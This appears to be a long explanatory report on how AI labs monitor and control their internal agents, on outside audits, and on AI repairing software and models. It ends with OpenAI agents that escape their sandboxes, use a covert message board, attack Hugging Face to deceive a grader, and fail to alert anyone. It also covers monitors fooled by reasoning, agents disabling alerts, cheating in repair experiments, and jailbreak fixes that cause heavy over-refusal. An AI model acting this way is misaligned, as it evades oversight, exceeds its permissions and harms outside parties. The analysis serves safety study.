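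Internal Codex traffic and training runs for the most advanced models go to the language model without passing through the probes first. OpenAI is moving towards checking them at least every 30 minutes. For less sensitive work, the investigator can alert people without first consulting the network records.

OpenAI monitors models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra most broadly. It covers every evaluation, every environment in which these models use tools, and every run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks). By November 18, monitoring extended to all internal deployments that use tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

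### Where people make the decisions

Before it starts, every OpenAI research job in which a model works as an agent must have an approved safety case, a structured argument from evidence about the job's risks. OpenAI does not think these safety cases are as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it calls that standard an aspiration, partly because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

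Once the job is running, AI systems decide which activity to examine further and which to dismiss. If they dismiss a harmful action, no person sees it unless a later audit finds it. When an alert reaches people, they review the evidence, inspect the affected systems and decide how to contain the problem.

In August, OpenAI also set a rule that staff should pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a top alert about it within 30 minutes. They don't have to prove that something is wrong first. This is a sensible default when agents can do a lot of harm in an hour, but someone has to be at work to apply it. As of October, only alerts about frontier training could summon staff at any hour. Alerts about other work went out only during working hours, and OpenAI had turned them off for internal Codex traffic.

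OpenAI's reason was false alarms, the problem that Axelsson described for intrusion detection in 1999. The company is working on an automatic pause that would take effect when nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would apply the August rule at night too. The training team also has a reason to keep a run going, because a pause delays its work. It therefore helps that the security team receives the same alerts.

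AI can already stop some work without waiting for a person. Certain critical alerts pause a job automatically, and in November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can cut any research job off from its model. Each job has an identification number, and whenever it needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. A researcher or an AI monitor can withdraw that permission, and the model stops producing output for the job within 35 seconds (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*).

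Control Room resembles the circuit breaker in Etzioni and Etzioni's comparison because it can stop an agent without understanding what the agent is doing. OpenAI designed it so that if the service breaks down or an attacker disables it, models refuse all requests until it recovers. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this safeguard already applied to research on frontier models in November and was due to extend to other research within days. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system.

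CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds start only once a person or a monitor has decided to intervene, and that OpenAI has not published how often Control Room stops jobs or how many of those stops follow false alarms. The research program around the model may also keep running after the cut-off, though it can get no more output from it.

OpenAI also monitors customers' use of its most capable models, but with less human involvement. The monitor can pause a conversation and give the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. OpenAI does not routinely pass these cases to its own staff, so customers often check alerts themselves. They may know what the agent was supposed to do, but they probably know less than OpenAI about how its models misbehave. OpenAI's promises not to retain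 some customers' data can also limit how much context the monitor has.

### What monitoring costs

OpenAI said in August that monitoring takes about 20% of the computing power used by the activity it covers. That is roughly one extra machine for every five running agents. Chief executive Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, that OpenAI had moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and the new monitoring systems. A company in a close race could save much of the computing power used for monitoring by reviewing only a sample of its agents' work, and outsiders would find it hard to tell that it was doing so.

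Acting on safety concerns also delays work. OpenAI paused Astra's training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and kept a larger training run on hold while it added new safeguards. In July it had taken an unreleased model away from its staff for further testing. One employee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, described the model as well loved and said its removal slowed the company's internal work.

The choice of model affects what a monitor catches. In OpenAI's tests, monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than monitors based on two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, partly because OpenAI had tuned the monitor's instructions for Sol. The company gave no detection rates, so outsiders can't tell how much safety a more expensive monitor adds.

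### What OpenAI's monitors have found

OpenAI first reported on its internal monitoring in March 2026. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the system at the time, in which a monitor built with GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed coding agents' sessions after they ended and sent suspicious cases to people. According to Blockchain News, the monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of sessions, or fewer than one per 10,000 sessions, and no alerts of the highest severity. OpenAI found its models too eager to work around restrictions to achieve a user's goal, but saw no evidence that they had goals beyond the task.

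These figures could mean that serious misbehaviour was very rare, or that the monitor missed it. Without the monitor's miss rate, it is impossible to tell which. The figures also covered only coding agents. The attack on Hugging Face four months later began in internal cybersecurity evaluations, where OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running.

OpenAI later replayed those agents' recorded behaviour with its expanded system switched on. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox. In the real incident, the agents breached Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours after that point. OpenAI believes the warning would have given staff enough time to interrupt them.

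The replay is good evidence that the current monitors can recognise this attack, and that leaving the evaluations unmonitored was a serious gap. It is much weaker evidence that the monitors would catch the next attack. OpenAI uses recorded incidents to test its monitors, so its engineers may have improved the system with this case in mind. Live agents, unlike recorded ones, might also change course if they noticed a monitor or if an attempt to stop them only partly worked. And one success is little evidence of reliability, because even a monitor that missed 95% of such attacks would catch one in twenty.

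A replay also cannot show how people would have responded to the alert. The agents escaped during an evaluation, and OpenAI now sends alerts about evaluations only in working hours. There are 63 hours between 6 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday, so an alert early in a weekend could be delayed beyond the 30 hours available unless it also paused the job automatically.

In September, an OpenAI model found a way to reach the internet during a training run, from an environment that should have been isolated, and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The company then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models. It resumed training on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet.

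This is better evidence than the replay, because nobody had scripted the escape and a person responded quickly. But it happened in frontier training, the one kind of work for which alerts can reach staff at any hour. The evidence is also selective, because OpenAI can't report an escape that its monitors and later checks missed. Cutting the connection was sensible because, if the isolation holds, it stops such escapes even when a monitor misses them.

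OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December, acknowledges several of these limits: monitors may miss misbehaviour, rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect, and findings from the work of OpenAI's own researchers may not hold elsewhere. Even a monitor that judges every action correctly is of little use if the agent it watches can switch off its alerts. In one example from the paper, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them too.

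OpenAI gives AI agents a large amount of computing power to provoke models into misbehaviour too rare to appear in daily work. These auditing agents change a model's tasks and surroundings, then adapt their next attempt to its response. They have found models using other people's login details and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI can then test whether its safeguards would catch such behaviour, which is a harder test than replaying a known incident.

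### Review after the fact at Anthropic

Anthropic mostly reviews its agents' internal work afterward, from transcripts. In Manheim and Homewood's terms this is oversight, and it comes too late to stop the action under review. Diario TI, which compared the three companies, reports that Anthropic's monitors are weaker models than the ones they watch. A separate monitor searches training data for cheating, and Anthropic says it does not penalize its models in training for what that monitor flags. OpenAI similarly leaves a model's reward unchanged when a training example triggers an alert, so that the model has no incentive to hide what it did.

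A less capable monitor is probably less able to collude with the agent it watches, but it may also be easier to fool.

According to Anthropic's risk report for August 2026, about half of the text that the company's agents process reaches a monitor. Anthropic says that most high-risk internal use takes place where monitors operate, but gives no percentage. It reviews some other traffic only by sampling 0.2% of it, and that traffic included several incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

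At a sampling rate of 0.2%, each transcript has a 1 in 500 chance of being reviewed. If an incident spreads over 100 transcripts and Anthropic samples each independently, the chance that at least one is reviewed is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. That chance reaches 50% at about 350 transcripts. Sampling at this rate can show how often a common problem occurs, but it will usually miss a rare one.

Researchers manually review about 50 transcripts a week, after a second stage filters out false alarms. That number is manageable, but problems can still take a long time to discover. On July 18 a Claude model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28. The company has since cut live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

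Much of this is public because Anthropic chose to publish it. In a commentary on the *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds some of the new information alarming but thinks better of the company for disclosing problems when it did not have to.

### Google DeepMind's plan

On June 18, 2026, Google DeepMind published a plan for controlling its own agents. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) presents the plan as a way to secure internal systems against agents that are increasingly capable and imperfectly aligned. The plan treats an agent as a company might treat an employee who could turn against it. The dangers include agents that evade monitoring, misuse sensitive access or quietly sabotage their work, according to *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (Axios, 2026). DeepMind borrows from security teams' existing methods for dealing with disloyal staff and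 from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques.

DeepMind has tested part of the plan. A prototype reviewed about a million completed tasks by coding agents, and DeepMind used what it learned to build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent. Most of the flagged events came from misunderstandings or overeagerness and showed no hostile intent. OpenAI's findings in March were similar, although monitors are also more likely to detect clumsy mistakes than careful sabotage.

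Kahn (2026) writes in Fortune that DeepMind published the plan partly to help other laboratories protect themselves. Flynn, DeepMind's vice-president of security, told Fortune that part of the plan was already in use. DeepMind has not said which part, and Diario TI found no published outside review of the company's monitoring.

### What outside evaluators found

Most of the independent evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks. Early in 2026, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, with substantial access to the company's systems and staff. METR (2026) reported several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had since fixed. None severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on its Opus 4.6 model, but very basic manipulation fooled the monitors. A software fault had also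 left some work by helper agents unreviewed, which Anthropic corrected within a day of learning about it.

In October METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. It agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards. It found areas with reduced coverage, monitoring that was too easy to disable, and human review that ran days behind. If METR is right, this reassurance won't last long, because Anthropic's models keep improving and keeping the risk low will depend more on the same safeguards.

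METR also reported that, in an incident involving Anthropic's model Mythos 5, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's chain of thought and about 50% when it could not. The likely explanation is that the model justified the actions in its reasoning and the monitor accepted the justification.

This was only one incident, but it supports Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's reasoning from auto mode. It also suggests that OpenAI's second layer may be vulnerable, because it reads the agent's reasoning before deciding whether to investigate. A company could run two reviewers, one with the reasoning and one without, and investigate whatever either flags. That would cost more and raise more false alarms, but an agent could no longer end the review just by giving a persuasive excuse.

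METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's monitoring from July 21 to August 11. They examined the version in place up to July 21, before OpenAI expanded it. About 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The evaluators also found ways an agent could delay or escape review. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one.

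METR first wrote that OpenAI had fixed all of them, then corrected this on October 29. The evaluators had not assessed OpenAI's later changes. A test of a system that changes every few weeks is soon out of date, and the public must then rely mostly on the company's own account of how well the system works.

### Figures that outsiders would need

DeepMind proposes to judge monitoring by its coverage, its ability to detect harmful behaviour and its response time. Together these determine how often monitoring stops harm. Let *c* be the share of harmful activity that the monitors cover, *d* the share of covered harm that they detect, and *t* the share of detected harm that someone or something stops in time. Then

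share of harmful activity stopped in time = *c* × *d* × *t*.

Suppose a company monitors 90% of harmful activity, detects 80% of what it monitors, and acts in time on half of what it detects. It then stops 36% of harmful activity. A perfect detector would raise this only to 45%, while acting in time on 90% of detections would raise it to about 65%. This company would gain more from staff on call at night, or from automatic pauses, than from a better monitor.

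Coverage has to refer to harmful activity, which is harder to measure than traffic. A company might monitor 99% of its agents' work and still leave out the most dangerous 1%. OpenAI's unmonitored cybersecurity evaluations were a gap of this kind. The public figures fall well short of what the calculation needs:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All tool use by its strongest models; earlier, about 10% of intended Codex traffic may have gone unreviewed | Most high-risk use, with no percentage; a 0.2% sample of some traffic | About a million coding tasks in a prototype |
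| Detection | No rates in its October account | In one incident, 1% of actions with the reasoning visible and 50% without | Proposed as a measure |
| Response | Top alerts usually within 15 minutes where paging is on | Human review days late, according to METR | Proposed as a measure |

Two researchers at Apollo Research, the organisation that tested auto mode, want outside evaluators to check such claims from inside the companies. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) lists six claims that a developer should be able to support. The first two are that monitors cover every internal use of its models and that they would detect an agent running without authorisation inside the company. The third is that the monitors can be trusted, which is uncertain because developers often build them from their own internal models.

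Apollo has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Apollo has a stake in the proposal because it would do some of the evaluating, but the proposal addresses the main weakness of the reviews so far, which were short and soon out of date. An evaluator who stayed inside a company could retest the monitoring after each major change and check whether staff responded to the alerts.

For a pilot assessment in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR said that, apart from exceptions it marked, the companies had withheld nothing from readers that was important to its conclusions. METR (2026) also states that it took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In the later reviews of OpenAI's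 and Anthropic's monitoring, however, each company could remove whatever it considered confidential before publication. Companies have good reason to keep some details secret, since a list of weaknesses would help an attacker. But they could publish coverage, miss rates and response times without describing any flaws, and these figures reveal much less about how to defeat a monitor.

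## AI that repairs software and other AI systems

Blocking a harmful action does not remove its cause. The agent may try something similar again, and other agents and hackers can still exploit any flaw in the software around it. The proposal therefore has AI repair faults as well as detect them, much as Kephart and Chess imagined for autonomic computing and as OpenAI now expects of its own models. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary software security, where AI finds flaws much faster than people fix them.

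### One repair, step by step

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw that the company's Mythos Preview model found in wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library used on billions of devices. The model also wrote a working attack that could forge certificates, so that a fake bank website would look genuine. wolfSSL's maintainers have since patched the flaw.

In a repair like this, AI does most of the searching. People choose which projects to scan, and the model lists every crash or suspected weakness it finds. Someone then has to confirm that each one is real, though software can do this for some flaws. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's researchers began with memory corruption, errors in how programs use memory, because crashes and checking tools confirm it objectively. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, outside security firms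 reproduce suspected flaws, rate their severity and write reports for the maintainers.

Either a person or an AI system can write the patch. In open-source projects, the maintainers usually write it, and many of them are volunteers. With Anthropic's *Claude Security*, a product for companies, the model writes the patch and a person inspects it before it ships. AI can also do some of the testing. Google DeepMind (2025) built CodeMender, an agent that changes the code, has an AI judge check that the program still works as before, and revises the patch if it doesn't. When DeepMind introduced CodeMender, its researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to a project, and the project's maintainers then decided whether to accept it.

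Organisations that use the software still have to install the new version. By convention, whoever found the flaw keeps the details private for about 45 days after a patch comes out, to give users time to install it. But delaying installation is becoming more dangerous. According to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each.

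If a patch breaks something, operators can try to restore the old version, as the accounting system in Kephart and Chess's example did automatically. But removing a security patch reopens the flaw at a time when attackers may know about it, so someone has to choose between leaving the service broken and leaving it exposed to attack.

### From flaws found to patches accepted

The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US military research agency DARPA from 2023 to 2025, gives a baseline for repair without human help. For the final, the organisers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code, and seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch them. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the systems found 54 and patched 43, taking 45 minutes per patch on average. Each successful task cost about $152. DARPA's results page instead gives 86% found and 68% patched, which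 match 54 and 43 out of 63, so the agency may have dropped seven planted flaws from the total.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They patched 11 in Java programs but none of the six in C, according to CyberScoop. These figures count patches written, whether or not maintainers accepted them. Projects accepted 72 of CodeMender's fixes in its first six months, according to TechRadar's *DeepMind's latest AI tool wants to detect and repair software vulnerabilities*.

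Project Glasswing operates on a much larger scale. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models had listed 37,966 suspected flaws in open-source software by November 2, 2026. Security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, including 3,225 that the firms had not checked, and maintainers had fixed 629, or 12% of those reported.

A later programme, Patch the Planet, pairs OpenAI's models with engineers from the security company Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the programme proposed 64 code changes across 19 projects in its first week. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that projects accepted dozens of patches from this first sprint and that an engineer reviews every finding before a maintainer sees it.

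| Programme | Flaws found | Patches written | Patches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, planted flaws | 54 of 70 | 43 | Not applicable |
| AI Cyber Challenge, real flaws | 18 | 11 | – |
| CodeMender, first six months | – | At least 72 | 72 |
| Project Glasswing, open source | 6,009 confirmed | 629, by maintainers | 629 |
| Patch the Planet, first week | Hundreds | 64 proposed changes | Dozens |

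A patch protects only the users who install it, and none of these figures measures how many did. Anthropic warns that the patches it counts may not be widely installed.

### Where the work piles up

The first backlog in Project Glasswing is in confirming suspected flaws. The firms have reviewed about one in six, and Anthropic says human review limits how fast it reports flaws. The second backlog is in patching. In May, maintainers needed two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. A post on Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, records that month's totals as 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched. By November, the number reported but not patched had roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

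Patrick Garrity is more critical in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, only 15 more than in September. The real total is probably higher, because the ledger covers only some of the findings and Garrity's own search found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. But even the higher figure of 629 fixes is small compared with the number of reports.

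Companies that repair their own code have moved much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These organisations had staff to do the work and could accept a patch without waiting for an outside volunteer. Much of the delay in open source therefore comes from a shortage of people with the time and authority to accept repairs.

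When the firms don't check reports first, maintainers have to do it themselves. In October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for all of them in bulk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic later lowered its count of direct reports after finding that many duplicated its other findings. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six described real but low-severity ones. The other nine were still undecided.

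That is far worse than the 94.2% of reviewed findings that security firms confirmed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains part of the difference: the firms' figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers choose not to fix. A maintainer also knows what the project is supposed to protect against, which an outside firm may not. Letting AI approve its own patches would shorten the queue, but it would remove the check that caught these mistakes.

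The Linux Foundation and about twenty companies are trying to reduce the load through a programme called Akrites. According to The Decoder, a central team checks reports and coordinates repairs. This should reduce duplication, since several companies may scan the same popular library and report the same flaw in different words. Maintainers keep the final say over their projects, and Akrites takes over a critical project only if it has no active maintainer, as a later post on Openwall points out.

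### Hurried patches and the November outages

Installing patches faster has its own risks. Microsoft's November 2026 security release fixed 1,235 flaws, compared with 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). If each fix independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking something at a given organisation, the chance of at least one fault would be 6% with 63 fixes and 71% with 1,235. Few organisations need every fix, but to keep the risk at 6% with all 1,235, each fix would have to be about one-twentieth as likely to break something.

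Between November 11 and 17, 2026, a series of outages drew attention to this risk. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said its own did not stem from AI, according to KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. The stated causes vary:

| Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|
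| Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix, combined with heavy traffic and reduced server capacity |
| Federal Aviation Administration | A router, installed during a cable replacement, that flooded the network |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| Apple | An internal update |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance, during which a patch failed, according to the director of national intelligence |

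Only the NSA's outage has an official explanation that connects it to flaws found by AI. In October, AI helped uncover serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including at the NSA, did not come back up as expected after the resulting patches. Singh reports in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times only that she suspected multiple patches were to blame. The PHP repairs also caused limited outages and delays elsewhere. Hurried repair can therefore cause faults, but it does not explain the whole series of outages.

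Microsoft had begun rolling out its faulty network fix over the summer, months before the outage. More testing would have helped only if it had reproduced the conditions that exposed the defect. For faults like this, it is more useful to install a change on a few systems first, watch it under real demand and keep a tested way to reverse it.

Observer also blames the way companies set priorities. Security teams want flaws closed, business units want their projects finished and senior managers want new AI products, but the same engineers have to do all three, and often nobody decides what comes first. AI could write and test more of the patches, but someone with authority over all three groups still has to decide how much risk of an outage to accept in return for closing a flaw sooner.

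### AI that repairs AI

When a trained model lies or flatters, there is usually no single line of code to correct. An engineer can instead train the model further until its behaviour changes, then check that nothing else has become worse. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do this work. They chose ten failures and, for each one, a small open model with plenty of room to improve. The models had roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

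| Failure | Behaviour to repair | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Obeying a harmful request in disguise | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in data | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Deception | Stating a known falsehood under pressure | Gemma-2-2B |
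| Hallucination | Making claims that a source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Writing about people differently because of their demographic group | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Olmo-3-7B |

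Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. An agent would propose a training method, write it up and train the small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Each score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

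share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that improves from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, found by multiplying the *n* shares together and taking the *n*th root. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the geometric mean is zero, so an agent could not succeed while neglecting one benchmark.

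The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers gave them no access at all to one further benchmark. An AI monitor read the code for each method before training and rejected any that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on the hidden benchmark. The gains held when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For almost every failure, the repaired models also did better in conversations where an AI auditor invented new situations. These audits were less independent than the benchmarks, because the auditor and the agents were all Claude models and another copy of the auditor judged the conversations.

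After the repairs, all ten models were worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. Each drop was within the margin of error, and the study's check for damage could not have detected a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. But if falls and rises were equally likely and independent, all ten models would get worse only about once in a thousand times. The damage is therefore probably real, and a company would have to decide whether the repair was worth it.

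Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, allowing up to eight hours per idea. The researchers' 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the highest-scoring of roughly 150. The agents' advantage may come mainly from cheap trial and error, since each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

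In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before that version had received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the repaired model scored 65% in AI-run audits, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was working to raise this audit score, so the result is weaker evidence of a lasting repair than the hidden benchmark results.

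### When a repair can be trusted

Chen and colleagues envision a process in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine those methods. The quality of the repair depends heavily on the tests. When the researchers scored one team of agents on a single prompt injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, that method closed 2.0% of one gap and made the other worse by 11.9%. In a similar experiment on jailbreaks, some methods raised the score by making the model refuse almost everything. One left it answering only 6% of harmless requests.

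A monitor also found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their methods. None of the study's reported results came from cheating. The monitor used the same model as the agents, so it may have missed some cases.

Repair by AI therefore seems to work where someone can measure success independently of the repairer, using tests too broad for a narrow trick to pass. The software programmes mostly meet this condition. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers knew where they had planted the flaws. In Project Glasswing, reviewers could check whether a flaw was real by reproducing it. By May they had checked 1,752 of the findings that the model rated high or critical in severity, and had confirmed 90.6% of them as real. They agreed that the flaw was that severe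 in only 62.4% of cases. Severity is harder to test because it depends partly on how people use the software.

Good measurement is not enough, however. Thousands of reported flaws remain unpatched because maintainers lack time, and Microsoft's defect appeared only under real demand. The measurement also has to be outside the repairing agent's control, because the agent might tamper with it, as some of OpenAI's agents have done with their own monitoring.

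*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the research on making more capable AI systems safe has no clear test of success. Automated research could therefore look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor AI notice, even if the agents were not trying to deceive anyone. Models scored near chance on TASTE when choosing between research proposals, which gives some support to this concern.

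Some failures have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet, or because they appear only after an agent has worked for days. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict such failures, and having AI build a realistic test from the first few examples. Either would help, but for now someone usually has to notice a new kind of failure before an agent can repair it.

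## Incidents in which oversight failed

OpenAI staff noticed signs of trouble three times before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Each time, the work continued or soon resumed.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", data that proves the agent got in. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company intended the agents to work in sandboxes with no internet access. The agents shared one service, an internal store called Artifactory, from which they could install software.

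### Three early warnings

The incident began during training on May 12, when an agent needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in Artifactory to ask whether another agent had it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. They could do this without breaking into anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login, which let them write to Artifactory as well as fetch software from it.

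By May 26, agents had found a way onto the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw some of the forbidden internet access. Someone should have told the people who handle security incidents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who responded to a related incident in July did not know about the message board or why the agents' messages mattered.

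During one training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the attack, agents increasingly probed the systems around them and shared data without permission. OpenAI found this trend only after the attack, when it searched the agents' written reasoning again with a monitor it had adjusted to look for such behaviour.

The second warning came on June 27, when a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many entry points on a network to see which ones respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network. They seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

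The tool worked in this case, and so did much of the investigation, but people then made the wrong decision. The proposal for AI monitors leaves this kind of decision to people. A test of hacking skill is supposed to produce hacking, so the sweep may have looked like part of the exercise. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule might have stopped the run, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real, but only if someone had ranked the alert highly enough.

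A week later the agents' heavy use of Artifactory knocked it offline. On July 5 responders found an unauthorised user account and software that let agents run commands inside the service. They withdrew the agents' shared login, blocked the known flaw and rebuilt Artifactory, which also wiped the message board. OpenAI let the evaluations resume on July 7. Just after midnight UTC on July 8 agents reached the internet again by another route, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

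The repair failed because it removed one flaw but left agents able to write to a service they all shared. *Black Hat OpenAI Presentation Digs a Deeper Hole*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, criticises OpenAI for cleaning up without removing the root cause and for discovering the message board through an outage rather than through monitoring. The later technical report is more damaging on this point, since it shows that monitoring had led staff to the message board a week before the outage.

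### Unmonitored agents

OpenAI ran these evaluations without its misalignment monitors. It also left out safeguards that it applies to customers' agents, including the standard set of instructions, because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses.

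METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 of the unmonitored agents found the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Nearly all ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

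Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. In *What Happened*, Mowshowitz suggests having a second model check an agent's report of a broken task, and a person then examine and fix the task. OpenAI now plans to reward agents during training for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

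Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they expected an AI grader to read their transcripts, the records of their commands and results, and fail any agent that had cheated to get its flag. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the grading worked, so that they could deceive the grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader, so an agent could have submitted its flag and passed. OpenAI did have monitors, but they were watching other work.

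The agents could also have acted as a check on one another, since they could read each other's messages. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part. In its search, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did. Some reasoned that this was not their job, and others saw no way to reach anyone. A channel for reporting to a person would be easy to add and would give agents a way to reach someone, but it would not address the belief that reporting was not their job.

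Agents sometimes restrained one another. One asked the others whether to email a dataset's owner to request access, and dropped the idea after another vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. But pressure from other agents could also override caution. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and went ahead. The agent that posted it had no authority to give permission, and no person who could have overruled it was watching.

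### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI did not knowingly stop the attack. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents shut down at the same moment. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13 and disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

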